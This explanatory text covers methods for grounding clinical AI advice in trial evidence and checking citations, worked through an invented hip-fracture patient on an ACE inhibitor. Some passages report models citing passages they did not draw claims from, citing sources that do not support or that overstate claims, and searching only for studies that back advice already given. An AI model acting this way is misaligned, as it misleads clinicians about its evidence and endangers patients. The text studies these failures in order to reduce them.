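Clinicians who tried it said the studies were intuitive and easy to understand, and they preferred them to an explanation of the AI's inner workings. Yang says in Healio's *Q&A* (2023) that this is because doctors are used to reading trials critically, whereas every model makes mistakes and even an AI expert with plenty of time would struggle to work out which patients it is wrong about. She expects the approach to suit settings where clinicians have more time, and hospitals without a librarian. Emergency physicians wanted a very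 brief summary of all the evidence, which is hard to write without losing an important detail.

Clinicians' preference for studies does not show that studies improve their decisions. A doctor may find a trial summary reassuring even though the trial excluded patients like hers. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of research on AI advice, concludes that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Yang and colleagues also mention the risk of de-skilling. Doctors who always receive a ready-made selection of studies may get worse at finding and judging studies themselves.

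### Matching a question to a trial

Yang also worked on an earlier system, *Clinical Evidence Engine* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), that shows how software can match a question to a trial. The team wanted clinicians to be able to search with a whole question. One example was how using povidone iodine-alcohol rather than chlorhexidine-alcohol affects the risk of infection for an adult in intensive care who needs an arterial catheter. When the team typed this question into PubMed, the main public database of medical papers, they got no results. Clinicians have only two or three minutes for a search like this, so they can't try many wordings.

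Medical students learn to write such questions with a template called PICO, which stands for population, intervention, comparison and outcome. In this example, the population is adults in intensive care with an arterial catheter, the intervention is povidone iodine-alcohol, the comparison is chlorhexidine-alcohol and the outcome is infection.

The Clinical Evidence Engine joins the question to the abstract of a trial report and feeds both into Clinical BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical and clinical text. The model estimates the probability that the abstract matches the question. The system repeats this for every abstract in its collection and ranks them by probability, highest first.

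To train the model, the researchers needed examples of questions with matching abstracts. They had 4,991 abstracts on cardiovascular disease, cancer and autism, in which medical experts and crowd-workers had marked the PICO elements, but no questions. So they made questions by stringing together the marked phrases from each abstract, using all the elements or only a few. They made four matching pairs and four mismatched ones for each abstract, then trained the model on 4,000 abstracts and tested it on the other 991.

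The model classified 99.44% of the test pairs correctly, but this figure overstates its ability. The test questions used phrases from the abstracts that the model had to match. A clinician who hasn't seen the abstract will use different words. Simple keyword matching scored 95.35% on the same test, which suggests that the test was fairly easy.

Half of the test pairs were matches, but almost everything in a real database is irrelevant to any one question. In one test run, the model accepted 24 of 3,964 mismatched pairs, or about 0.6%. At that rate, a search through 100,000 unrelated abstracts would produce about 600 false matches. The clinician would then depend on the system to rank the right trial near the top, but Hou and colleagues did not test the ranking because they had no suitable dataset. The mismatched pairs may also have been easier to reject than the near misses in a real search,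 such as a trial of the right drug in the wrong patients.

The system also extracts the PICO elements from an abstract so that a clinician can quickly see whether a trial involved patients like hers. A second model labels each word as part of the population, the intervention or comparison, the outcome, or none of these, and the system joins neighbouring words with the same label into phrases. For a question about prostate cancer, the system extracted "patients with locally advanced prostate cancer" as the population and "overall survival" as one of the outcomes.

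This second model has an F1 score of 0.74 in the paper's text and 0.73 in its results table. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct labels that it finds. Precision was 0.70 and recall was 0.76, so about three in ten of the model's labels were wrong and it missed about a quarter of the correct ones.

Even with perfect labels, the clinician would still have to do some reading. The intervention and the comparison share one label, so in a trial of stopping a drug versus continuing it, she could not tell from the label which was the intervention and which was the comparison. The outcome label marks what the researchers measured, such as survival, but not which treatment worked better.

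### Assistants that write the answer

Newer literature assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. They typically turn the clinician's question into one or more searches, rank the passages they find in papers and guidelines, and pass the top-ranked ones to a language model, which writes the answer. If the search misses an important trial, the model can still write a fluent answer that gives the clinician no sign of the omission.

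Many doctors already use such tools. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a career information service for doctors, 45% used OpenEvidence, an app introduced in 2024, the Miami Herald reports. That was nearly three times the share who used ChatGPT. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, calls the app a tool, not an oracle. The reference product UpToDate also has an AI tool.

An assistant that answers from an edited reference benefits from the editors' judgement about which studies matter, but its answers may be out of date until the editors have reviewed a new trial. An assistant that searches journals directly can find the trial sooner, but the software then has to weigh it against older research.

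The survey shows that doctors find OpenEvidence useful, but this is poor evidence that its answers are accurate. Hospital librarians' records offer a better test. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* (2025) took questions that clinicians had sent to medical librarians and compared a GPT-4 tool's answers with the librarians' evidence summaries. This avoids the main flaw in the Clinical Evidence Engine's test, where the questions were written from the abstracts. To test applicability as well, the markers would have to check whether each answer mentions important differences between the patients in the studies and the patient in the question.

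### The hip patient as a PICO question

The hip patient's ACE inhibitor raises a question that someone should ask before the operation:

- **Population:** a 74-year-old with high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease who takes an ACE inhibitor and needs surgery for a broken hip under general anaesthesia.
- **Intervention:** stopping the ACE inhibitor before surgery.
- **Comparison:** taking it up to the day of surgery.
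- **Outcome:** low blood pressure during the operation, and kidney injury, other complications or death afterwards.

Guidelines have differed on this for years. In 2014, the European societies for cardiology and anaesthesiology advised doctors to consider stopping the drug in patients with high blood pressure, while the American cardiology bodies said it was reasonable to continue it. Both recommendations were weak because there were few good trials.

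*Continuation vs Discontinuation of Renin-Angiotensin System Inhibitors Before Major Noncardiac Surgery* (Legrand, Falcone and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of Stop-or-Not, the largest trial designed to answer the question. The drugs are ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers, which act on the same hormone system. The researchers randomly assigned 2,222 patients at 40 French hospitals either to keep taking their drug until the day of surgery or to stop 48 hours before, which meant taking the last dose three days before the operation.

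| | Stopped | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Death or major complication within 28 days | 22% | 22% |
| Acute kidney injury | 11% | 11% |
| Low blood pressure during surgery | 41% | 54% |
| Median time with low blood pressure | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |

Patients who continued had low blood pressure more often and for slightly longer, but they did not have more complications. The trial can't rule out a small difference, because the 95% confidence interval for continuing ranges from three fewer to four more patients with a serious complication in every hundred.

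The result for low blood pressure needs some caution because the anaesthesiologists knew which patients had stopped the drug. The trial counted low blood pressure as a mean arterial pressure below 60 mmHg or any need for vasopressors. An anaesthesiologist who expected trouble in a patient still taking the drug might have given a vasopressor sooner, which would have increased the count. But patients who continued the drug also spent more time with a measured pressure below 60 mmHg, which is harder to explain by early treatment.

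Later reviews had similar results. *Evaluating the risks and benefits of continuing versus withholding renin–angiotensin system inhibitors* combines seven randomised trials with 8,741 patients. Low blood pressure during surgery was about a third more common in patients who kept taking the drugs, with no clear difference in deaths, kidney injury or cardiovascular complications. *Perioperative management of renin–angiotensin system inhibitors* combines five trials with 2,848 patients and adds that patients who stopped had nearly twice the odds of acute high blood pressure. It also reports that staff in seven UK hospitals had stopped the drugs for 248 of 316 patients. *Preoperative angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitor or angiotensin receptor blocker use*, a study of heart surgery, cites a third review with similar conclusions, which covers five trials with 10,773 patients.

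An assistant should not present these reviews as three independent confirmations, because the first two probably both include patients from the Stop-or-Not trial. The trial was published at the end of August 2024, and the searches for those two reviews ran until September and October of that year.

An assistant might also retrieve a summary instead of the paper. If the summary is wrong, the assistant could cite it accurately and still mislead the anaesthesiologist about the trial. The American College of Cardiology's *Stop-or-Not* (2024), a news item, links continuing the drug to better outcomes after surgery than stopping it, but the trial showed no such benefit. The College's *Impact of Renin-Angiotensin System Inhibitors Continuation on Outcome After Major Surgery* (2024) correctly reports that stopping did not improve outcomes.

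### Comparing the trial's patients with this one

The trial's patients resemble the hip patient in some ways but differ in the most important one. The last column of the table is a judgement about this invented case.

| | Stop-or-Not | Hip patient | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Median 68, with about a quarter over 73 | 74 | Fair |
| High blood pressure | 98% | Yes | Good |
| Drug | 46% on an ACE inhibitor, 54% on an angiotensin receptor blocker | ACE inhibitor | Good |
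| Chronic kidney disease | 9%, with the most severe cases excluded | Yes | Weak |
| Type of surgery | 9% orthopaedic | Broken hip | Weak |
| Urgency | Planned surgery only | Urgent | Poor |

The trial excluded emergency surgery. Its protocol, *Impact of renin-angiotensin system inhibitors continuation versus discontinuation on outcome* (Legrand, Futier and colleagues, 2019), defines this as surgery needed within 48 hours. Surgeons usually aim to repair a broken hip within a day or two, so many patients like this one could not have joined the trial.

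Patients with a fracture also could not have followed the instructions in Stop-or-Not for stopping the drug, because nobody knows three days before a fall that they should take their last tablet. At most, the ward team can withhold a dose or two, which Stop-or-Not did not test. These patients may also be in pain, dehydrated and losing blood, any of which could change how the body copes with the drug.

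A system that reads only abstracts would miss this problem. The Stop-or-Not abstract describes patients "scheduled to undergo a major noncardiac surgery" and doesn't mention that the trial excluded emergencies. The full paper does, but only the protocol gives the 48-hour definition. Even a perfect PICO extractor working from the abstract could list the trial as a good match.

The trial's results for kidney disease need a different kind of caution when applied to the hip patient. Among the 198 patients with kidney disease, 39 of the 96 who continued the drug (41%) had a serious complication or died, compared with 33 of the 102 who stopped (32%). With so few patients, the difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 13% lower risk to an 82% higher one for those who continued. Legrand and colleagues considered the results consistent across subgroups. An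 assistant that quoted only the two percentages would make the evidence for stopping look much stronger than it is.

The trial is still useful to the anaesthesiologist. The drug probably makes low blood pressure under anaesthesia more likely in urgent operations too, because it weakens one of the body's ways of keeping the pressure up. She has good reason to expect a fall and have a vasopressor ready, but less reason to assume that the fall will be harmless. Legrand and colleagues suggest that their patients did well because staff quickly corrected the pressure, and they are unsure whether patients would do as well in hospitals with fewer resources. A frailer patient may not do as well either.

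A system could also choose the wrong paper by requiring a match on hip fractures. *The use of angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitors or angiotensin II receptor blockers* (Chu, Wang and Chu, 2023) studied older people with hip fractures, many of whom had high blood pressure. A search engine that compares words might well rank this paper above Stop-or-Not. But the study compared survival and walking over the following year between people who used the drugs and people who did not. Its population closely matches the hip patient, but it doesn't answer the anaesthesiologist's question, which is about a dose before surgery.

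### Searching for support

The main objection to showing studies beside AI advice is that the system may search for studies that support advice it has already generated. Medicine has so many papers that a thorough search can find some support for almost any advice. Clinicians learn very little from seeing three supporting studies if the system would have found three even for bad advice.

Hou and colleagues unintentionally give an example in an imagined scenario, where a nurse practitioner is assessing a 15-month-old girl for autism. The standard tests indicate autism, but the nurse practitioner doubts it because the girl is securely attached to her parents. An AI system that analyses video gives a 54% chance of autism. The Clinical Evidence Engine then writes a search query that includes "Autism Spectrum Disorder", the diagnosis in question. The top result is a trial of a parenting programme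 for children who already have that diagnosis. The engine extracts a statement that attachment behaviour in autistic children is strikingly similar to that of other children, and Hou and colleagues say this confirms the diagnosis.

If secure attachment is equally common in children with and without autism, it is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 54%. The passage answers the nurse practitioner's doubt by showing that a securely attached child can be autistic, but it gives her no new reason to think that this child is. She needs a study that compares children with and without autism, and a query that already contains the diagnosis is a poor way to find one.

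The vasopressor alert could lead to the same mistake. Legrand and colleagues discuss four randomised trials of whether preventing low blood pressure during surgery reduces complications. In INPRESS and the trial by Wu and colleagues, patients whose doctors tried to prevent low blood pressure had fewer complications. Neither a larger trial by Wanner and colleagues nor POISE-3, which had 7,490 patients, found this benefit. A system that has already recommended the vasopressor and searches for benefits of preventing low blood pressure could show the anaesthesiologist only the two trials that found a benefit. She would then get the wrong impression of the evidence, even though every citation was accurate.

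Yang and colleagues seem aware of this danger. They say their prototype draws on evidence of a suggestion's robustness and applicability "or the lack thereof". In the Newswise press release, Yang says the aim is to help doctors understand whether the AI is likely to be right or wrong in each case. A system that looked only for supporting research would be much less useful for this.

#### Retrieving contrary studies

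The simplest remedy is to leave the AI's advice out of the search. The system can build the query from the patient and the decision, for example whether to give a vasopressor now or wait, and search for the benefits and harms of both options. It can then show the advice next to whatever it finds.

Developers can test whether this works by running the system twice on the same patient, once with the advice "treat now" and once with "wait". Both runs should return the same studies, because the patient and the decision haven't changed. If the studies differ, the advice is influencing the search. The written summaries need the same test, because a language model could receive all four trials and still write mostly about the two that support the advice.

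A system that always presents one study for and one against would make a settled question look open. It would be better to show all the main trials, or to give the number and size of the trials on each side. Even a fair search can find only published trials, and those with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

#### Showing the quality of each study

Clinicians also need to know how researchers reached a result. Before Stop-or-Not, an observational study had linked stopping these drugs 24 hours before surgery to an 18% lower risk of death, stroke or heart attack. But doctors had decided who stopped, so the two groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured. When Legrand and colleagues assigned patients at random, they saw no such advantage, although they counted a different mix of complications and stopped the drugs earlier. An assistant that presents both studies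 should show which one was randomised.

Clinicians need more than a label such as "meta-analysis" to judge how strong the evidence is. *Preoperative Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme Inhibitor Use and Its Effect on Intraoperative Hypotension* pools three randomised trials with two cohort studies, in which researchers follow groups of patients without assigning treatments. Meta-analyses are usually ranked near the top for strength of evidence, but pooling doesn't remove the weaknesses of the cohort studies.

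The search may also turn up a study protocol, which has no results. *Tight intra-operative blood pressure control versus standard care* (Moppett, White and colleagues, 2017) describes the plan for HIP-HOP, a randomised trial in people having a hip fracture repaired. The trial's question is much closer to the alert than Stop-or-Not's is, so an assistant should use the protocol to look for the trial's results, but should not cite it as support for the vasopressor.

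#### Stating mismatches with the patient

No trial matches a patient in every respect, so a system is more useful if it returns imperfect matches and states the differences that could change the result. The hip patient is only slightly older than most people in Stop-or-Not, which probably matters little. The urgency of the operation matters a great deal, because it rules out stopping the drug the way the trial did.

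A language model could draft this comparison from the full paper, the protocol and the patient's record. It would have to treat missing information as unknown, so if an abstract doesn't mention emergencies, the model should not conclude that the trial included them. As with guideline passages, someone would also have to check that the model had not overlooked a diagnosis in the record.

Retrieving more trials may not fill the gap. SPACE, a British trial of the same question, also enrolled only patients having planned surgery, according to *Preoperative N-terminal pro-B-type natriuretic peptide and myocardial injury*. An assistant that cited both trials would base its answer on more patients, but the evidence would fit this patient no better.

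For the hip patient, the note beside the advice could be short: "In a randomised trial of 2,222 people having planned surgery, those who kept taking this type of drug had low blood pressure more often than those who stopped, but did not have more complications. The trial excluded urgent operations and included few people with kidney disease." After reading that, the anaesthesiologist could have the vasopressor ready before the first incision.

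## Checking that the cited source supports the claim

A note about a trial helps the anaesthesiologist only if it matches what the researchers reported. She is unlikely to open the paper to check, so developers have begun to automate this check.

Suppose the text under the vasopressor alert reads "Give a vasopressor now. Early treatment prevents kidney injury in hip fracture surgery", followed by a reference. The table gives five invented examples of how that reference could fail to support the advice.

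| Failure | What she would find if she looked | How software could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A reference number that leads nowhere | Look up the number |
| The source exists but does not support the claim | A real paper on eye surgery | Compare the claim with the text |
| The source supports a weaker claim | A guideline saying that doctors "may consider" a vasopressor once the pressure has dropped | Compare every detail, including the strength of the advice |
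| A newer source has replaced it, or the journal has retracted it | An old edition, or a trial withdrawn because of false data | Check the date and any retraction notice |
| The source is sound but does not apply to this patient | A good trial that included only planned operations | Compare the trial's entry rules with the patient's record |

Software that compares a claim with a passage can catch unsupported and overstated claims. It will also accept claims that cite a retracted trial, or a good trial of patients unlike the one being treated, because the trial's text still supports the claim.

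Even when a cited source supports a claim, the model may have got the claim from elsewhere, as the experiments on post-rationalization found. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) mentions newer work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a retrieval-augmented model and found that it can cite a passage without having drawn the statement from it.

### Invented references and wrong ones

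Early language models often invented references. In early 2024, Wu, Wu and colleagues measured this with SourceCheckup, an automatic test described in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* They had GPT-4 write 1,200 questions, each based on a web page from the Mayo Clinic, UpToDate or a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five models answered the questions and listed their sources. The software split each answer into statements and downloaded the sources, and GPT-4 judged whether any of them supported each statement.

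Models without web search gave working web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time. The Internet Archive had copies of at most 6.5% of the broken links sampled from any one model, so few of them were to pages that had since disappeared. GPT-4 with web search did not invent addresses, but about 30% of its statements had no support in any source it listed, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Across the five models, that share of answers ranged from about 50% to 90%.

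The judge's verdicts matched the consensus of three doctors for 88% of 284 pairs of statements and sources. However, the judge was lenient in accepting a statement if any source in the answer supported it, even when the statement cited a different one.

These models are now outdated, and newer ones with access to medical databases rarely invent references. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations from three models and found that only 0.7% were to sources that did not exist. Even this simple check can go wrong. Jeong's software at first counted requests that a database had temporarily refused as missing records, which made invented references look more than ten times as common as they were.

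A working link can still lead to the wrong paper. One model wrote that mRNA vaccines remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited a real article about eyes that does not mention vaccines. The percentage was roughly correct and the answer named the right trial; only the reference number was wrong. The table shows how often two AI judges found that a real citation did not support its claim.

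| Model | Real citations | Unsupported, judged by GLM-5.1 | Unsupported, judged by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

GLM-5.1 rated a further 46.7% of citations as supporting only part of the claim, leaving 37.4% with full support. Both judges saw only the title and abstract, so they could have missed support in the rest of the paper. But when Jeong repeated the check on 149 citations using the full text, the share without support was almost the same, at 16.1%.

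No medical expert has checked these verdicts, and the non-experts who looked at some of them flagged fewer citations than the AI judges did. The questions were also unsolved research problems, so there may be no paper that supports a firm answer. Jeong warns against using the test to guide patient care. We can reasonably conclude that citing real papers that don't support the claim is now a much bigger problem than citing invented ones, but how often this happens in a hospital system could be quite different.

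### Quotes that support only part of a claim

A system can spare clinicians from opening a source by quoting the relevant words next to each claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models can do this. A language model wrote 222 questions based on four American guidelines, which covered heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Fourteen models then received the relevant guideline sections and had to attach an exact quote to every claim in their answers.

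Ordinary software can check that a quote appears word for word in the guideline. A judge model then decided whether the quote supported every point in the claim. If the quote supported only some of the points, the judge looked for the missing evidence in the rest of the text the model had read.

| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Claims fully supported by the quote | Claims supported after the wider search |
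|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99.8% | 66.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.5% | 60.3% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.9% | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.5% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
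| GLM-5.2 | 90.2% | 36.3% | 81.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 55.2% | 21.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

A claim can be correct even if the quote cited for it doesn't fully support it, so Claude Opus 5's score of 37.1% does not mean that the rest of its claims were wrong. In one answer, it recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week, so a clinician would have to open the guideline to check that detail. The Claude models wrote more long sentences, which were harder to support, but GPT-5.4 did better than they did at every sentence length.

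Overstated claims are more serious. A model may turn something doctors can consider into something they must do, or apply advice for people with diabetes to everyone. In the hip case, changing "may consider" to "give" would turn the anaesthesiologist's choice into an instruction. The judge found 49 overstated claims among Claude Opus 5's 645 quoted claims (about 8%) and 23 among GPT-5.4's 527 (about 4%).

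The test was easier than real use because the answers were always in the guidelines, but most models improved when Zhang and colleagues told them explicitly that the quotes must support every point. The judge's decisions closely matched the labels two people gave to 70 cases, although both people had co-written the paper.

The results of these studies don't establish a trend, because each study checked support differently. SourceCheckup accepted support from anywhere on any listed page, Jeong's judges mostly read abstracts, and Zhang and colleagues counted only the quoted words. These differences could entirely explain the fall from 30% unsupported statements in 2024 to 16% unsupported citations in 2026.

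### Atomic fact-checking

An atomic claim is a statement small enough for someone to check on its own, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer". Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*, describe a system that breaks an answer into such claims, checks each one against guidelines and corrects the errors. It works as follows:

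1. The system finds the seven guideline passages most similar to the question, and GPT-4o writes an answer from them.
2. GPT-4o splits the answer into atomic claims, typically about seven.
3. The system retrieves seven passages for each claim, and GPT-4o labels the claim true or false.
4. GPT-4o rewrites the claims it labelled false and checks them again, up to three times.
5. GPT-4o rewrites the whole answer with the corrected claims.

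Each claim can then link to the passage that fits it best. GPT-4o ranked the correct passage first 75% of the time and in its top three 91.9% of the time. A clinician who sees only one link will therefore sometimes see the wrong passage, even when the claim is true.

The new search in step 3 is important because if GPT-4o misread a passage or worked from an irrelevant one, it might repeat the mistake when it checked the claim against the same text. Retrieving new passages improved the results in the researchers' experiments.

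The advice to the anaesthesiologist might break down into these claims:

- The guideline recommends a vasopressor when mean arterial pressure falls below 65 mmHg.
- Preventing low blood pressure during surgery reduces kidney injury.
- The patient has chronic kidney disease.
- The patient should have a vasopressor now.

The system could check the claims about the threshold and kidney injury against guidelines, but it would have to look in the patient's record for the kidney disease. No document contains the claim that this patient should have the drug now, because that depends on what is happening in the operating room.

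#### The results

The researchers tuned the system on 50 questions about prostate cancer. They then tested it on 60 new questions about prostate and breast cancer, a set of neurology questions, and 40 questions from real cases at a tumour board, where specialists meet to agree on treatment for individual cancer patients.

| | Tuning set | New cancer questions | Tumour board | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
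| False claims the system flagged | 78% | 47% | 44% | 52% |
| Flagged claims that really were false | 66% | 100% | 97% | 86% |
| Hallucinations detected | 50% | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| Inaccuracies detected | 58% | 50% | 24% | 50% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 12% | 40% | 10% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 6% | 4% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives lower detection rates for inaccuracies, 50% in the tuning set and 25% in the new cancer questions.

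Outside the tuning set, the system missed about half of the false claims, but the claims it flagged were usually false. A clinician should take a warning seriously, but treat the absence of one as only weak evidence that a claim is true.

The paper's summary mentions a 40% improvement in overall answer quality, but 40% is the share of tumour board answers that improved, not the amount by which they improved. One of the lead authors rated those answers under a colleague's supervision. Four physicians rated the answers to the new cancer questions without seeing each other's verdicts, and found improvement in only 12%.

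An earlier conference abstract by Domres, Vladika and colleagues, *Development and Validation of a Fact-Checking Algorithm to Enhance the Explainability*, reported better results. The system detected 50% of hallucinations and 58% of inaccuracies in answers to 40 questions about prostate cancer. It improved 42% of answers and made 2% worse. The full paper reports the same detection rates for its 50 tuning questions, but there the system improved only 20% of answers and made 8% worse.

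The 50% figure is also based on very few cases. About 1% of the 428 claims in the tuning set, or roughly four, were hallucinations, so the system caught about two of them.

#### Simpler methods and harmful corrections

Large models may not need a procedure as elaborate as atomic fact-checking to improve their answers. On AMEGA, a test with 20 patient cases and 1,307 marking criteria, fact-checking raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5, while having the model criticise and revise its own answer raised it to 28.3. However, self-criticism gives the clinician no links to follow. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B improved from 20.2 to 24.5 with fact-checking and only to 21.0 with self-criticism, so hospitals that run small models on their own computers may benefit most from fact-checking.

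A checker that rewrites claims can introduce errors. MedGemma, a medical model, flagged 83% of false claims in the tuning set, compared with GPT-4o's 78%. But when MedGemma flagged a true claim, its rewrite made the claim false 44% of the time. Displaying the original claim, the correction and the passage together would let a clinician notice such errors.

The later journal version, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, also found larger gains in smaller models. It mentions a randomised trial in which showing clinicians linked claims was associated with greater trust.

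### Checking statements against the patient's record

Advice can cite a guideline accurately and still be wrong about the patient. VeriFact looks for such errors by comparing a text with the patient's record. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested it on summaries of hospital stays.

VeriFact splits both the summary and the notes in the record into either sentences or atomic claims. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 related facts from the notes, with their dates and the type of note they came from. A language model then labels the statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". According to one summary, staff had put a patient on a ventilator because of worsening septic shock, a collapse in blood pressure caused by infection. In the notes, the reason was a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported".

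To measure its accuracy, Chung and colleagues had clinicians label 13,290 statements about 100 patients. Three clinicians judged each statement, and further discussion settled the cases where all three disagreed. The table shows the results for summaries written by a language model.

| | Sentences | Atomic claims |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFact's best agreement with the clinicians' final label | 92.7% | 88.8% |
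| Agreement between individual clinicians | 84.7% | 88.5% |

The paper overstates its results when it suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability to check facts. VeriFact's score measures agreement with a settled majority verdict, while the clinicians' score measures their agreement with each other. The abstract also compares VeriFact's 92.7% for sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% for atomic claims. For atomic claims alone, the two scores are almost the same.

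High agreement is also easier to achieve when most statements are correct. A language model had written these summaries from the same notes that VeriFact searched, so the notes supported most of what it wrote, and a checker that approved everything would also have scored well. Clinicians found doubtful statements much harder to judge. Their agreement fell to 34% on atomic claims that at least one of the three had labelled "not supported". Selecting claims with at least one objection lowers the figure by itself, but the clinicians' verdicts are still least certain on doubtful claims, which are the ones a checker is most needed for.

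For summaries written by people, VeriFact's agreement was about 79%, even when it only had to separate supported statements from the rest. Doctors had included things they knew from conversations or notes VeriFact couldn't access. A similar problem could arise when a clinician adds new information to an AI-written draft.

A sentence often contains several claims, some of which may be true and others false. Splitting it into atomic claims allows each one to be checked separately, but the splitting can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including an ultrasound scan of the heart, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The software turned this into a claim that the heart scan showed no infection around the eyes.

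#### Errors in the record

VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, so it can't detect an error that is already there. Staff may copy an outdated diagnosis from one note to the next, and even after someone corrects it, VeriFact can retrieve the old notes as evidence. If the hip patient had stopped the ACE inhibitor a month ago and nobody had updated the list of medicines, VeriFact would mark the claim that the patient still takes it as supported. Readings from the badly placed pressure sensor would cause the same problem if the monitor saved them to the record and VeriFact used them.

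Comparing dates would help with medicines, since a system could show that the last mention of the ACE inhibitor is a year old. It wouldn't catch the sensor's false readings, because they are the newest data in the record.

VeriFact also checks only what a text contains. A summary that leaves out the patient's kidney disease could pass with every statement supported.

### Outdated sources and the wrong patients

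An outdated or retracted source needs a different kind of check. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a fully supported claim may rest on an old source, which is another reason to remove old guideline editions from the search. For trials, a developer could regularly compare each reference with a list of retracted papers, because a journal can retract a trial after the system has stored it. This is simpler than judging whether a passage supports a claim. It is harder to detect that a new trial has overturned an old one, because the old paper may carry no notice.

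A system for matching patients to clinical trials might also help detect cited sources that don't apply to the patient. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes this system, called VERDICT. A language model splits the trial's entry rules into separate conditions and looks for each one in the patient's record. It marks each value as observed, filled in by a stated policy, or unresolved. A logic program then works out whether the patient qualifies, which assumptions the decision depends on, and what would reverse it.

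Developers could use the same method to check whether the patient would have qualified for a cited trial. For the Stop-or-Not trial of blood pressure drugs before surgery, the hip patient's result might read: "Would not have qualified, because the operation is urgent. Assumes that the kidney disease is not severe." The anaesthesiologist would see that the patient does not match the trial's criteria and that the severity of the kidney disease is unknown.

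If the language model misreads the record, the logic program can't correct the error. Eligibility is also stricter than applicability, because trial results often hold for people who could not have joined the trial. As with mismatches on a PICO question, the display should show how the patient differs from the eligibility criteria and let the clinician judge how much that matters.

### When a claim has no clear verdict

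All of these systems assume that a claim has a correct label. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, argue that this assumption often fails in medicine. They gave five clinical experts health claims from Reddit posts, each with ten summaries of randomised trials that software had retrieved. The experts judged which trials were relevant and whether the evidence supported the claim.

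In the final round, the experts each judged five claims and found no relevant trial in 20 of the 25 judgements. One person had asked whether grapefruit changes the effect of two epilepsy drugs, which no randomised trial had tested. Some claims involve no treatment that a trial could test, and for others a trial would be unethical, impractical or not useful enough to run.

The experts also interpreted the claims differently. Someone with ADHD had written that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", which could mean easing menstrual symptoms or skipping periods. The writer's real concern was that their medication seemed to stop working for part of each month. The experts thought this belief was mistaken, but disagreed about whether to take it into account when judging the claim about herbs.

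Experts can disagree about even a clear claim. If pineapple juice eases sinus trouble slowly and someone claims it works within days, one expert may call this a small inaccuracy and another a harmful falsehood. The experts' agreement on whether the trials supported a claim was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They often accepted one another's written reasons even when they had labelled the claim differently.

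The study covered few claims, and its software may have missed relevant trials. The claims also came from members of the public, whose questions are usually vaguer than a clinician's. The study doesn't show that checking medical claims is impossible. People seem to agree much better on whether a passage supports a claim than on whether a claim is true. The two people who labelled quotes for Zhang and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.85 on a similar scale, although the comparison is rough because the claims were different.

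The vasopressor advice raises both kinds of question. Two anaesthesiologists would probably agree on whether a guideline recommends treatment below 65 mmHg, but they might disagree on whether "early treatment prevents kidney injury" is true, because the trial results conflict and the claim doesn't specify how early or in which patients.

#### What designers can do

Joseph and colleagues suggest that a system should discuss a claim with the user more than judge it. When a claim is ambiguous, the system should ask what the person means. If it finds no relevant evidence, it should tell them so, suggest a related question that has an answer, or decline to give a verdict. It should also present the views of several experts when they disagree. When no trial exists, it should use other kinds of studies and clearly label weaker evidence.

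A long exchange is impossible while an alert is on the screen, but a developer could define "early" and "low blood pressure" before the system goes into use and display the definitions beside the advice.

The labels should also distinguish between a false claim and one that the sources don't cover. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CHECK that does this. A language model checks separately whether a database supports a claim and whether the database contradicts it. If the database does neither, CHECK labels the claim a "coverage gap". A second program then tests whether several models give stable answers to reworded versions of the question. CHECK sends coverage gaps to a person for review, as well as claims on which the two programs disagree.

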